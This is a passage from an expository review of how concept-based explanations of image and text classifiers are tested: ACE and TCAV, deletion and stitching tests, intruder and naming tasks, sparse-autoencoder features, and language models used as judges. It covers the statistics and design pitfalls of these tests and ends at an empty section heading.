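# Testing concept-based explanations with human judgements, concept deletion and stitching

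## Concepts and the claims to be tested

Concept-based explanation methods are used to make sense of trained neural networks. Most of them address image classifiers, which take in a grid of pixel values and return one score for each class on a list, such as "zebra" or "police van". A classifier computes these scores through layers of arithmetic with millions of learned numbers that nobody has labelled. A concept-based explanation describes which concepts account for the predictions and how much each one matters. A concept is a property that many inputs share and that a researcher can show to people as a set of examples, such as a dozen image pieces with stripes. Anyone who offers such an explanation claims that people see each concept as one thing and that the network's predictions depend on it. These two claims need separate tests because either can be true while the other is false.

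The older way to explain why a network labels a photograph "police van" is a saliency map, a heatmap over the pixels. Software calculates how much the class score would change with a small change in each pixel, and colours the most influential pixels brightest. If the bright area covers the side of the van, the network may be responding to the lettering, the paint or the edge of a window, and the map cannot show which. The map also describes only one photograph. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this limit with maps of two cat pictures, in one of which the ears are brighter. The maps do not show how much ears matter for "cat" in general. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2023) discusses a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that a network labels "shovel". A heatmap marks the influential pixels but does not explain the mistake.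 The CRAFT method points to two concepts: dirt, which is common in pictures of shovels, and the ski trousers of people who clear snow.

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) gives an answer of this second kind for the police van. It reports that the wheel and the police logo matter to the classifier, but the asphalt under the van does not, even though asphalt appears in almost every photograph of the class. This claim is about the class as a whole, and it is specific enough that it could be shown to be false.

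### How ACE finds concepts

Earlier concept methods required a person to choose each concept and collect examples of it. People may not think of the right concepts, so Ghorbani and colleagues designed ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation) to extract concepts from the photographs of a class without labelling. They ran it on Inception-V3, a widely used classifier trained on the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photograph collection, and explained 100 of those classes, chosen at random.

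For each class, they took 50 training photographs and divided each one three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, using SLIC, a fast algorithm that groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour. The three resolutions are meant to capture whole objects, parts of objects and textures. Inception-V3 accepts only one image size, so ACE resizes each segment to that size and fills the uncovered area with uniform grey. Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* that resizing distorts a segment's proportions and discards information about its original size.

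ACE then passes each segment through the network and records its representation, the list of numbers that the network computes for it at a given layer. Ghorbani and colleagues used a late layer named "mixed_8" as a compromise, since earlier layers are better at matching colours and textures and later ones at matching objects. ACE measures how alike two segments are by the straight-line distance between their representations. K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, uses this distance to sort the segments into 25 clusters, and ACE keeps the 40 segments nearest to each cluster's centre.

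Next it drops the clusters that are too rare to belong to the class. For example, one patch of grass in one photograph can yield many similar segments, which form a cluster unrelated to police vans. It keeps a cluster if the segments come from more than half of the photographs, if they come from more than a quarter and outnumber the photographs, or if there are more than twice as many segments as photographs. These counts must refer to the clusters before trimming, since no trimmed cluster has more than 40 members. The remaining clusters, such as those of wheels, logos and asphalt, are the candidate concepts.

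Fifty photographs at 145 segments each make about 7,250 segments, and 25 clusters of 40 hold at most 1,000, so ACE discards roughly six segments in seven before it scores anything. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) object to this in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, because ACE provides no way to get from the clusters back to the network's output, and so no way to measure how much of the prediction was lost with the discarded segments.

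### The TCAV score

ACE ranks the surviving concepts by TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), an importance score that Kim and colleagues had developed for concepts chosen by hand. The score requires a direction in the space of representations that stands for the concept. To find it, Kim and colleagues train a linear classifier to separate the representations of the concept's examples from those of random images. The classifier's boundary is a flat surface, and the concept activation vector is the vector at right angles to it that points towards the concept's side.

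The second ingredient is a derivative. For an image $x$, let $f_l(x)$ be its representation at layer $l$, let $h_{l,k}$ be the function that the rest of the network applies to that representation to get the score of class $k$, and let $v_C^l$ be the vector for concept $C$, scaled to length one. The sensitivity of the class score to the concept is

$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v_C^l .$$

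It is positive if a very small step towards the concept raises the class score, and negative if such a step lowers it. The TCAV score is the share of images in the class for which it is positive:

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k,l} = \frac{1}{N_k} \sum_{i=1}^{N_k} \mathbf{1}\left[ S_{C,k,l}(x_i) > 0 \right],$$

where $x_1, \dots, x_{N_k}$ are the images of class $k$ and the term $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 if it does not. If a step towards "police logo" raises the score of 45 police van photographs out of 50, the logo has a TCAV score of 0.9.

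The count uses only the sign of the sensitivity. A concept that raises the score very slightly in all 50 photographs gets 1.0 and outranks one that raises it a great deal in 45. Ghorbani and colleagues describe the resulting score as an approximation to a concept's average positive effect, which is generous because it ignores the size of every effect. Kim and colleagues note that one could use a measure that takes magnitude into account.

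They also warn that any set of images, even a random one, produces some vector. To guard against this, they train the vector many times, typically 500, against different batches of random images, and accept the concept only if the resulting scores differ significantly from 0.5 in a t-test. This filters out meaningless directions, but the score still measures only the reaction to a tiny step at one layer. Fel and colleagues add that such derivatives are noisy in neural networks, and noisier the further the layer is from the output. The effect of removing a concept entirely has to be tested separately.

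### Three properties and their tests

Ghorbani and colleagues list three properties that the concepts in an explanation should have. They decline to define "concept" precisely and do not claim that the list is complete.

*Meaningfulness* requires that an example of the concept means something on its own and that different people attach similar meanings to it. A patch of fur may meet this requirement, but a single pixel does not. Ghorbani and colleagues tested meaningfulness with a naming task. They showed people four segments of a concept beside four random segments from the same class, then asked them which group was more meaningful and to describe the group they chose in one word.

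*Coherency* requires that a concept's examples look alike and look different from the examples of other concepts. In the intruder test for coherency, a judge sees several examples of one concept and one that doesn't belong, and has to pick out the intruder.

This test comes from research on text. A topic model sorts the vocabulary of a document collection into topics, each a probability distribution over words. Researchers had usually judged such models by how well they predicted unseen documents. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) tested whether people could make sense of the topics. The researchers took the five most probable words of a topic, added an intruder that was improbable in that topic but probable in another, shuffled the six and asked eight paid workers to pick the odd one out. With dog, cat, horse, pig, cow and apple, nearly everyone picks apple.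 With car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue and Zaire, people can only guess, so their answers vary. On articles from the *New York Times* and Wikipedia, the type of model that was generally best at predicting unseen text produced the topics in which workers found the intruder least often. Chang and colleagues suspected that this model's topics were correlated, so that an intruder could come from a closely related topic and be hard to spot. If they are right, part of the low score reflects the choice of intruder and not the topic.

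Ghorbani and colleagues define a concept as *important* for a class if it must be present for the network to classify images of that class correctly. They tested importance by removing concepts from images, adding concepts to empty images, and stitching segments of the top concepts together on a blank background. In each test, they recorded how often the network gave the right class.

The removal and addition tests also derive from *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017), which defined two kinds of region within a single picture. The smallest sufficient region is the smallest part that alone allows a confident classification, and the smallest destroying region is the smallest part whose removal prevents one. Ghorbani and colleagues replaced regions with concepts. Smallest sufficient concepts (SSC) are the smallest set of concepts that is enough for the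 right prediction, and smallest destroying concepts (SDC) are the smallest set whose removal makes the prediction wrong. Because a concept belongs to a class rather than to one photograph, Ghorbani and colleagues report accuracy over many photographs.

### Necessary and sufficient

The definition of importance covers only necessity. But SSC and the stitching experiment both measure sufficiency, which is a different property. From the stitching experiment, Ghorbani and colleagues conclude that their concepts are important enough to be sufficient.

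*Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) gives the textbook definitions, in which *x* is sufficient for *y* if *x* implies *y*, and necessary for *y* if *y* implies *x*. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) supplies a procedure for measuring each in a network. One measures how necessary a feature is by changing that feature alone and counting how often the output changes, and how sufficient it is by holding it fixed, letting everything else vary, and checking whether the output stays the same.

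Two imaginary classifiers show how far the answers can diverge. The first outputs "police van" whenever the picture contains a police logo or a van's wheel. If a picture contains both, deleting either one leaves the prediction unchanged. Neither concept is necessary, so by the strict definition neither is important, although the network uses nothing else. The smallest sufficient set has one concept, and the smallest set whose deletion destroys the prediction has two. The second classifier requires both the logo and the wheel. Each concept is therefore necessary but not sufficient, so the smallest sufficient set has two concepts and the smallest destroying set has one.

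Either-or redundancy is familiar from causal explanation. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes a beetle whose wings grow long at certain temperatures if it carries either of two mutations. The temperature is necessary, but neither mutation is, because either one is enough at those temperatures. Photographs probably contain a lot of this redundancy. A police van, for example, has a logo, lettering, a light bar and a characteristic shape. If so, a test that deletes one concept at a time will underrate all the redundant concepts. Deleting concepts cumulatively helps, because the test eventually removes the backups too.

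So an experimenter who reports only insertion or only deletion has answered half of the question. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) makes this case formally and describes sufficient and necessary explanations as incomplete but complementary. In its experiments, many common explanation methods failed to reliably identify necessary or sufficient features.

### Convincing concepts and used concepts

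Coherence depends on how people see a concept's examples. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the network computes, whether or not anyone finds it convincing. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, separate the two by how one checks them. Studies with people can assess whether an explanation is understandable. Measuring faithfulness requires a surrogate, a function that is meant to reproduce the network's output from the explanation alone, and a comparison of the two outputs.

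A concept can be coherent and have no part in the prediction, because a layer encodes more information than any one class score uses. For example, the segments in the asphalt cluster look alike and people can name the concept, but the classifier's score for "police van" depends little on it. In the last layer of many networks, the score of a class is $\phi \cdot w + b$, where $\phi$ is the image's representation, $w$ is a fixed list of weights for the class and $b$ is a constant. Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, split $\phi$ into one part per concept, plus a remainder that no concept covers, and multiply each part by $w$ to get its contribution. A part at right angles to $w$ contributes zero, even if it is large and its examples form the tightest cluster.

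The reverse case, in which the network uses a concept that people find odd or senseless, is harder to observe. Sometimes the concept is recognisable but unexpected. For "basketball", ACE ranked the players' jerseys above the ball, and when Ghorbani and colleagues inspected 50 training photographs, they found a jersey in 48. In an example from Dabkowski and Gal, the smallest sufficient region of a picture of seals contained parts of a face and some whiskers. A person would struggle to recognise it, but the classifier was over 90% confident in "seal". Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that things the network treats as similar may not seem similar to humans. For instance, ACE returned separate concepts for wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces, all with similarly high TCAV scores, and Ghorbani and colleagues could not say whether the network represents them differently.

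They do report that incoherent concepts never reached the five most important in any of the 100 classes. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because ACE removes outlying segments and rare clusters before scoring, so much of what might look incoherent is never ranked. In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) object more broadly that methods for explaining an already trained network assume in advance that concepts are specific to a class, small in extent or aligned with human expectations. A method built on such assumptions will tend to return concepts that do well with human judges, whatever the network computes.

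Fel and colleagues call the resulting danger confirmation bias, and by 2025 several groups were treating it as the field's main weakness. *FACE* (2025) describes faithfulness as a requirement of these methods that is often under-examined. Kumar and Ahuja used a surrogate they designed themselves and report that many visually compelling explanations are not faithful. This finding depends on the surrogate being fair. They also reject deletion tests entirely as a measure of faithfulness, so the tests themselves are now in dispute.

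### Other ways of finding concepts

The tests apply to any method that produces and ranks concepts, and ACE has many successors. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes ACE and these successors as forms of dictionary learning, in which each method approximates the network's representations by combining entries from a short learned list. ACE assigns each segment exactly one entry, its cluster centre, while the other methods allow mixtures of entries.

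ICE, from Zhang and colleagues, replaces the clustering of segments with non-negative matrix factorisation, which writes the representation at each position of an image as a sum of a few non-negative components. This sum is an approximate representation that can be fed to the rest of the network to measure what the explanation has lost. CRAFT, from Fel and colleagues, applies the same factorisation to rectangular crops, which need no grey fill. It repeats the factorisation at earlier layers to split a muddled concept into sub-concepts, and scores each concept by how much the output fluctuates when the concept's strength varies at random. MCD, from Vielhaben and colleagues, lets a concept span several directions instead of one. The contributions of all concepts and the remainder add up to the class score, apart from the constant. HU-MCD, from Grobrügge and colleagues, keeps that scoring but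 takes its segments from Segment Anything, a large pretrained segmentation model, and masks the surroundings inside the network's layers instead of filling them with a colour.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) do not use segments and usually do not use classes. An SAE is a small network that learns to rewrite a representation as a much longer list of units, only a few of which are active for any input, and to rebuild the original from them. Researchers developed SAEs largely on language models and then applied them to vision, where the units can correspond to object parts, textures and other attributes, according to *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026). *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) lists SAEs among the most widely used methods for extracting concepts. Each unit, or SAE feature, is a candidate concept. *Interpretable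 and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats explanations built from these features as hypotheses and tests them by changing the features and observing the effect on the network.

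## The intruder test

An intruder test measures a concept's coherence. The experimenter samples a few of the concept's examples, adds an intruder from outside the concept, and shuffles the items so that their order doesn't reveal the intruder. A judge who doesn't know what the concept stands for then picks the item that doesn't belong. The concept's score is the share of such trials in which the judge finds the intruder.

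The score has to be compared with chance. A judge who guesses blindly is right in 16.7% of trials with six options, 20% with five and 25% with four. If judges either recognise the intruder or guess at random, an accuracy of $p$ with a chance rate of $c$ means that they recognised it in a share

$$\frac{p - c}{1 - c}$$

of the trials. An accuracy of 30% therefore corresponds to recognition in 16% of trials with six options, but only 7% with four.

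Researchers could also ask people to rate how well a set of examples fits together. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) describes both approaches for topic models. Raters usually score a topic on a three-point scale, while the intruder task tests whether people can spot the item that doesn't belong. Because an intruder question has a right answer, judges cannot raise the score by being generous.

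*An Automatic Approach for Document-level Topic Model Evaluation* (2017) describes a companion task in which the judge sees a document and four topics, only three of which the model assigned to it. The same design would work for an image and its concepts. It tests whether a method assigns concepts to the right inputs, which a coherent set of examples does not guarantee.

### ACE's near-perfect score

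Ghorbani and colleagues gave 30 participants a questionnaire of 34 questions with six images each, and discarded the first four questions as practice. Fifteen of the remaining questions used concepts that ACE had discovered, and the other fifteen used concepts from Broden, a collection of hand-labelled images. On average, participants found the intruder in 14.9 of the 15 questions on discovered concepts (99%) and 14.6 of the 15 on hand-labelled concepts (97%). Ghorbani and colleagues conclude that ACE's concepts are coherent.

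Each percentage is based on 450 answers, and the averages imply about 3 mistakes on the discovered concepts and 12 on the hand-labelled ones. A few ambiguous images in Broden, or slightly easier intruders for ACE's concepts, would account for the gap, so it doesn't show that a clustering algorithm forms more coherent groups than people do.

The hand-labelled questions are still useful as a control with known answers. People had already sorted those images, so a low score would have meant that participants misunderstood the task or the questions were faulty. But when people score 97% on the control, the test can barely rank methods. A method with much tighter concepts than ACE's could score at most one percentage point higher, and a method with looser concepts might also reach 99% if the intruders were easy enough. People later did much worse on ACE's concepts in a matching task, so the intruder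 test was probably too easy to reveal real weaknesses.

All 30 participants answered the same 15 questions, so the result is less general than the number of participants makes it look. Even if the 15 concepts were a random sample of everything ACE found, and all of them were coherent, up to 18% of ACE's other concepts could still be incoherent at the usual 95% confidence level.

*Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023) reports a smaller test in which eight participants, three of them domain experts, answered four intruder questions without a mistake.

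### Where the intruder comes from

When scores are near the maximum, the most direct way to lower them is to choose an intruder that is harder to spot. Ghorbani and colleagues describe theirs only as conceptually different from the other images, so it is unclear how difficult their questions were.

An intruder from another class is usually easy to find. Suppose a method has grouped the wheels, windows and bumpers of police vans into one cluster. If the intruder is a piece of coral reef, anyone can spot it because the other pieces all come from vehicles. The cluster then passes the test even though it mixes several concepts, because the judge only had to recognise the class.

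Choosing an intruder from the same class removes this shortcut. Fel and colleagues tested CRAFT this way. *Sparks of Explainability* describes showing participants five crops from one class, one of which came from a different concept of that class. The researchers then compared concepts with the sub-concepts that CRAFT splits them into, and reported that the sub-concepts were more coherent. A same-class intruder fits the definition of coherency better because a concept's examples have to differ from those of neighbouring concepts, not just from unrelated images.

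The intruder test can also be too strict. Suppose the intruder among four of ACE's shiny ocean surfaces comes from its separate concept for calm ones. People may then fail to spot it even though both clusters are uniform. The low score would reflect a duplicated concept, the same problem that Chang and colleagues suspected in their correlated topics. An experimenter can distinguish duplicated concepts from muddled ones by running the test once with intruders from other classes and once with intruders from the same class. A duplicated concept should do well in the first version, while a muddled one may fail both or only the second. If a concept fails only the second, looking at the concept it gets confused with will usually show which problem it has.

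The difficulty of an intruder test depends on how alike the examples look to the judge. In *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, the researchers took the intruder from another concept they had found in the same neuron. Some neurons react to several unrelated things, so even concepts that are close together in the network can look obviously different to a person. That may be why none of the judges made a mistake.

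Many experimenters draw the intruder from another concept chosen at random, as *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition* (2023) did in its ten questions with five options each. The difficulty then depends on which other concepts the method found. A method that returns twenty varied concepts gets easier intruders than one that returns twenty similar ones, so a comparison between the two doesn't separate how coherent the concepts are from how varied they are. Drawing the intruders for all methods from one pool would avoid this.

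A judge can also find the intruder for a reason unrelated to the concept. The 72-participant user study in *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) includes a sample question with five animal pictures. The intruder is the only bird, but it is also the only animal with a black coat. A judge who notices either difference can answer correctly and get the same score.

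Finally, the judge needs to know the material. After each question, Hoyle and colleagues asked crowdworkers whether they were familiar with the words and, if not, whether they could still answer confidently. Familiarity matters most for specialised subjects. A layperson may fail to find the intruder among five tissue samples because they lack training, even if the concept is fine.

### Strong and weak examples

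A concept's strongest examples are the segments nearest the cluster's centre in ACE, and the inputs that activate the feature most in an SAE. Researchers tend to show these because they are the clearest, which makes the concept look more coherent than it is. ACE's 99% figure likewise covers only the most typical segments, because ACE keeps only about one in seven.

In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) argue that the images that most strongly activate a feature of a vision SAE are not enough to establish what it stands for, as closely related categories show. If the top ten images all show a red bird on a branch, the feature could stand for the colour, the bird or the branch. They therefore raise or lower the feature's activation, turn the altered representation back into an image and see what changes.

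Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, kept the intruder test but sampled from the whole range of activation. They trained four SAEs on different layers of SmolLM2 135M, a small language model, and tested people on 56 features. For each feature, they collected text passages that activate it and sorted them by activation strength into ten groups of equal size, called deciles. Each trial used four passages from one decile, chosen at random, and an intruder that activated other features but not this one. Each passage was 32 tokens (words or parts of words) long. They highlighted the tokens that activated the feature and, in the intruder, a similar number of random tokens.

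Human accuracy was 65% overall and 78% in the strongest decile, against a chance rate of 20%. Showing people only the strongest decile would have made the features look 13 points better. About a third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. The best features stayed above 75% even in their weakest deciles, while the others fell more sharply.

Paulo and Belrose served as the human judges. They knew what SAE features tend to look like, and they saw several trials of each feature, so they could learn its theme as they went. To limit this, they mixed the features at random and hid the decile from the judge. Even so, 65% may well overstate what readers without this background would achieve.

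They also used the test to check whether a feature means the same thing at every activation strength. In this version, all five passages activated the same feature, but the intruder came from a different decile of activation strength. If a feature only detects whether something is present, passages that activate it strongly and weakly should look alike, and the judge should score about 20%, which is chance. If it measures degree, as a feature for "how angry the text is" might, the judge should easily spot an intruder from a distant decile, whether it activates the feature more or less strongly than the other passages.

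Neither pattern appeared. Llama 3.1 70b, a language model that served as the judge, picked out one passage from the weakest decile among four from the strongest in 51% of trials. When one strong passage was among four weak ones, the model picked it out only about 13% of the time, worse than guessing. The strongest examples of many features are therefore a poor guide to the rest. The model may have scored so low in the second case because weak passages have so little in common that any of them looks more out of place than the strong one.

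### How many trials

A concept's score is an estimate from a limited number of trials. If the true accuracy is $p$ and there are $n$ independent trials, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} .$$

At 65% accuracy over 10 trials, the standard error is about 15 percentage points. Two standard errors on either side give a range of 35% to 95%, so the score hardly distinguishes a poor concept from an excellent one. The standard error falls to about 11 points with 20 trials, 7 with 50 and 5 with 100.

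Paulo and Belrose ran an average of 10 to 20 human trials per feature and sorted the features into bins 20 points wide, from uninterpretable to very highly interpretable. With errors of 11 to 15 points, many features near the middle of the scale must have landed in a neighbouring bin by chance. This does not undermine the overall average, because errors on individual features largely cancel out.

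The number of concepts tested is the main limit on the precision of the average. If concepts differ by about 25 points, the mean over 56 of them has a standard error of 3 to 4 points, and running hundreds of trials on each would reduce it only slightly. To compare two methods, an experimenter should therefore test many concepts a few times each, but judging whether one particular concept is coherent takes dozens of trials on that concept.

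These have to be new trials, each with fresh examples and a fresh intruder. Asking 30 people the same question shows precisely how hard that question is, but it tests only one set of examples from the concept. If that set happens to include an odd photograph among the genuine examples, asking more people won't correct for it.

When many concepts are tested, some meaningless ones are also likely to pass by chance. With five options, a judge who guesses at random gets at least 5 out of 10 right about 3% of the time. If 5 out of 10 is the pass mark, about 33 of 1,000 meaningless features would pass, and anyone who shows only the features that passed would include them.

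### Four methods and paid participants

In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the test to compare methods. They recruited 42 judges with no stake in the outcome through Prolific, an online panel, screened them beforehand and paid them $10.50 an hour. Each question showed four text examples with the relevant parts highlighted. One example was an intruder, so a judge guessing at random would pick it 25% of the time.

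The study covered four methods that find concepts in text without labels: ECO-Concept, the researchers' own method, and the earlier Cockatiel, Concept-Shap and ProtoTEx. Each method supplied 20 concepts for each of seven datasets, and three people answered each question.

| Dataset | ECO-Concept | Cockatiel | Concept-Shap | ProtoTEx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | 77% | 67% | 55% | 50% |
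| Beer reviews | 75% | 63% | 48% | 50% |
| Hotel reviews | 77% | 67% | 48% | 48% |
| Film reviews | 90% | 83% | 63% | 68% |
| News articles | 90% | 77% | 68% | 75% |
| Real and fake news on Twitter | 87% | 85% | 85% | 73% |
| Citations in scientific papers | 70% | 68% | 43% | 35% |

Unlike ACE's two scores, these can be used to rank the methods. ECO-Concept comes first on every dataset, but not always by a meaningful margin. The percentages are consistent with 60 answers each (20 concepts times three people), which gives a standard error of about 6 points at 70% accuracy. On the Twitter and citation datasets, ECO-Concept leads Cockatiel by one answer out of 60.

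Across the seven datasets combined, ECO-Concept scores 81%, Cockatiel 73%, Concept-Shap 59% and ProtoTEx 57%. The gap between the top two is 8 points, with a standard error of about 3 points if all answers are independent. Three people judged each question, so the answers are not quite independent and the true uncertainty is larger. ECO-Concept is probably better than Cockatiel by this measure, and both are clearly better than the other two.

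Human judges were especially important here because ECO-Concept uses language models in its training. One model summarises each concept, another uses the summary to highlight matching words in new texts, and training penalises concepts for which these highlights differ from the classifier's. ECO-Concept's lead with human judges is therefore better evidence than a lead with a language model as judge, which might only have reflected this training.

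### Language models as judges

Many researchers now use a language model as the judge anyway, mostly because of cost. *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (2026), which ran a word intrusion test with people on a specialised collection of documents, lists the cost of human annotation among the main obstacles to such tests. Hoyle and colleagues paid their workers the equivalent of $15 an hour, or about 8 cents for a 20-second answer. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) spent $28.76 to run 5,640 trials with a language model, about half a cent each. An SAE can have many thousands of features, so testing all of them with people is rarely practical.

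The best evidence in favour of such judges comes from Paulo and Belrose, who accept a language model only as far as its judgements correlate with those of people. They ran Claude Sonnet 3.5 on the same 56 features, with 50 trials for each. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and equals 1 if they are identical, was 0.85 between the model's scores and the human ones. On a smaller set of 40 features with three to five trials each, the two human judges' scores correlated with each other at 0.87. Claude's scores correlated about as well with those of one judge, at 0.86, but less well with those of the other, at 0.69.

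The correlation concerns only the order of the features, and Claude mostly scored them lower than people did. Paulo and Belrose take this as good news, since it suggests that the model is not finding convoluted patterns that people would miss. It also means that a language model's score is not interchangeable with a human one. The choice of model matters too. Llama 3.1 8b, the smallest they tried, was right in only 27% of trials and correlated least with people, at 0.64, so a coherent feature could look meaningless if it were scored with that model.

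Paulo and Belrose also tried replacing the language model with a far smaller program that turns each passage into a list of numbers and checks whether the lists for passages that activate a feature are close together. This is fast, but its scores correlated with human accuracy at only 0.48. They suspect that the scores reflect the passage as a whole and depend too little on the highlighted tokens.

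Topic-model researchers largely stopped asking people to judge coherence once automatic scores were found to correlate well with human judgements. Hoyle and colleagues examined 40 papers that presented new neural topic models and claimed better coherence, and found no human evaluation of coherence in any of them. But the original correlation came from an older kind of model. When Hoyle and colleagues tested newer models with people, some models came out ahead on the automatic scores but not in the human judgements.

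The same could happen with concepts. A correlation measured on 56 features of one small language model does not establish that a judge can be trusted with images or molecules. Some studies already use model judges with no human participants. For example, *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) compared vision SAEs using ratings from Claude Haiku 4.5, which was not told which SAE had produced each feature. The model rated features instead of taking an intruder test, but it is still unclear whether people would agree with its judgements.

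### A judge that followed one cue

Jedryszek and Crook's study shows how an intruder test can measure something narrower than the experimenter intends. They examined Boltz-1, an open model that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds. The researchers tested 141 features of an SAE trained on one of the model's middle layers, hoping to find some that represent biologically interesting sites.

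In each trial, Claude Sonnet 4.6 received four stretches of 33 amino acids that activated the feature and one intruder, with the relevant amino acids highlighted. Each feature had between 24 and 54 trials. Jedryszek and Crook counted a feature as interpretable if the model identified the intruder in at least half of the trials, and 17 features passed. If they had only required accuracy significantly above chance at the 5% level, 61 would have passed. About 7 would be expected to pass that test by luck even if every feature were meaningless.

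They then replaced the language model with a simple rule that uses only the kinds of amino acid in the highlights. Over all 5,640 trials, the rule was right 36.3% of the time and the language model 34.3%, even though the language model was given the proteins' names and notes on their biology. Of the 17 features that passed with the language model, 16 also passed with the rule.

The language model could have reached an equal score in a different way, so Jedryszek and Crook looked at 150 trials in which the most common highlighted amino acid was the same in the intruder as in the genuine examples. Without a difference in that amino acid as a cue, the model's accuracy was 15.3%, no better than guessing, compared with 34.6% in the other trials of the same features. The instructions probably contributed to the model's reliance on this cue, because they told it to start from the simplest explanation,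 the literal identity of the amino acids.

A feature that responds only to tryptophan is coherent, because amino-acid identity is a concept. But a pass should not be taken as evidence for a richer concept, such as "amino acids that hold a zinc atom in place". Jedryszek and Crook checked such descriptions separately against biological databases, and these checks, rather than the intruder test, showed that some features did track context. Of the 16 passing features whose descriptions made a testable claim about context, 11 had that claim confirmed. One zinc feature matched the known zinc sites even though it failed the intruder test with a score of 42%.

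Jedryszek and Crook recommend matching the intruder to the genuine examples on the shallow cue. If four stretches have highlighted histidines, the intruder should have them too, and only the surroundings should differ. For images, the cue might be colour or background, so a test of "police logo" could use an intruder with the same blue and white paint but no logo. They have not yet run a full test with this design, since their 150 matched trials arose by chance. Scoring a simple rule alongside the judge takes almost no extra work and shows whether matching is necessary.

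Highlighting can also reveal which example is the intruder. Jedryszek and Crook centred the genuine stretches on the point where the feature was most active, so the middle amino acid was normally highlighted. When the intruder's highlights were placed at random, a program given only the positions of the highlights could identify the intruder in 80.4% of trials. Jedryszek and Crook therefore copied the intruder's highlight pattern from another genuine example, and the program's success rate fell to 20.4%, almost exactly chance. Paulo and Belrose matched only the number of highlighted tokens and placed the highlights at random. They do not report a similar check, so random highlights on uninformative words may have helped their judges identify the intruder.

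An intruder test can also make good concepts look meaningless. In an early pilot, every feature scored close to chance. This made Jedryszek and Crook suspicious, so they built a known-answer control from 20 features that clearly responded to one particular amino acid. Any working judge should have found the intruder for these features, but accuracy was 17%.

The cause was the limit on the length of the judge's answer. With 16 tokens, the model often ran out of space before it had named an option, and the software counted this as a mistake. With 512 tokens, accuracy on the same features rose to 97%. Under the 16-token limit, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 86% because it tended to reply with just the number, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 13%. The wording of the question mattered much less, with accuracies between 85% and 97%.

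In a second control, Jedryszek and Crook took each of the five stretches from a different feature, so there was no shared pattern to find, and the judge scored 17%, in line with guessing. Neither control can replace the matched intruders. All 20 features in the first control stand for single amino acids, so the controls confirm that the judge can recognise amino-acid identity, but not that it can recognise context. Passing the intruder test also does not show that the network learned the concept, since even untrained networks can yield coherent features.

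## Naming and matching tests

A judge can find the intruder among six image pieces without being able to say what the other five have in common. Two judges who answer correctly may also have different concepts in mind, such as "wheels" and "round dark shapes". In a naming test, people put the concept into words, and the experimenter checks whether their words agree. In a matching test, they have to recognise the concept in a new image.

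### ACE's one-word descriptions

Ghorbani and colleagues gave 30 participants a naming task of 19 questions and discarded the first four questions as practice. Participants chose between a concept's segments, shown with the photographs they came from, and random segments of the same class, then described their choice in one word.

Participants picked the concept's segments over the random ones 95.6% of the time, or about 430 times out of 450, compared with 50% by chance. The random segments made this easy. Four random segments from the police van class might show a patch of sky, half a wheel, some asphalt and most of a van. Any four segments that look alike would stand out next to these, even grey smudges that nobody could name. The choice therefore mostly tests coherence again. A better comparison would be four segments that match in colour and texture but come from different things.

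The descriptions give more information about meaning. On average, 56% of participants used the most frequent word or a synonym of it (the paper's figure caption gives 55%), and 77% of the descriptions were one of the two most frequent words. In one question, 19 participants wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". Someone had to decide to count "face" and "head" as one answer, separate from "person". Under this rule, 63% of participants agree. The figure would be 90% if "face" and "head" also counted as descriptions of a person, and below 63% if only identical words counted.

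The share of participants who give the most frequent word is also higher than the rate at which individuals agree with each other. With 19 people giving one word, 8 giving another and 3 each giving a word no one else used, the most frequent word has a 63% share, but two participants picked at random would agree only 46% of the time.

Ghorbani and colleagues included hand-labelled concepts for comparison in the intruder experiment but report no such comparison for the naming task, so it is hard to say whether 56% is high. They also did not compare the words people used for different concepts of the same class. If people write "car" for the wheel, the window and the bumper, they agree perfectly on each concept, but the names don't distinguish the concepts.

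### Judging names instead of counting them

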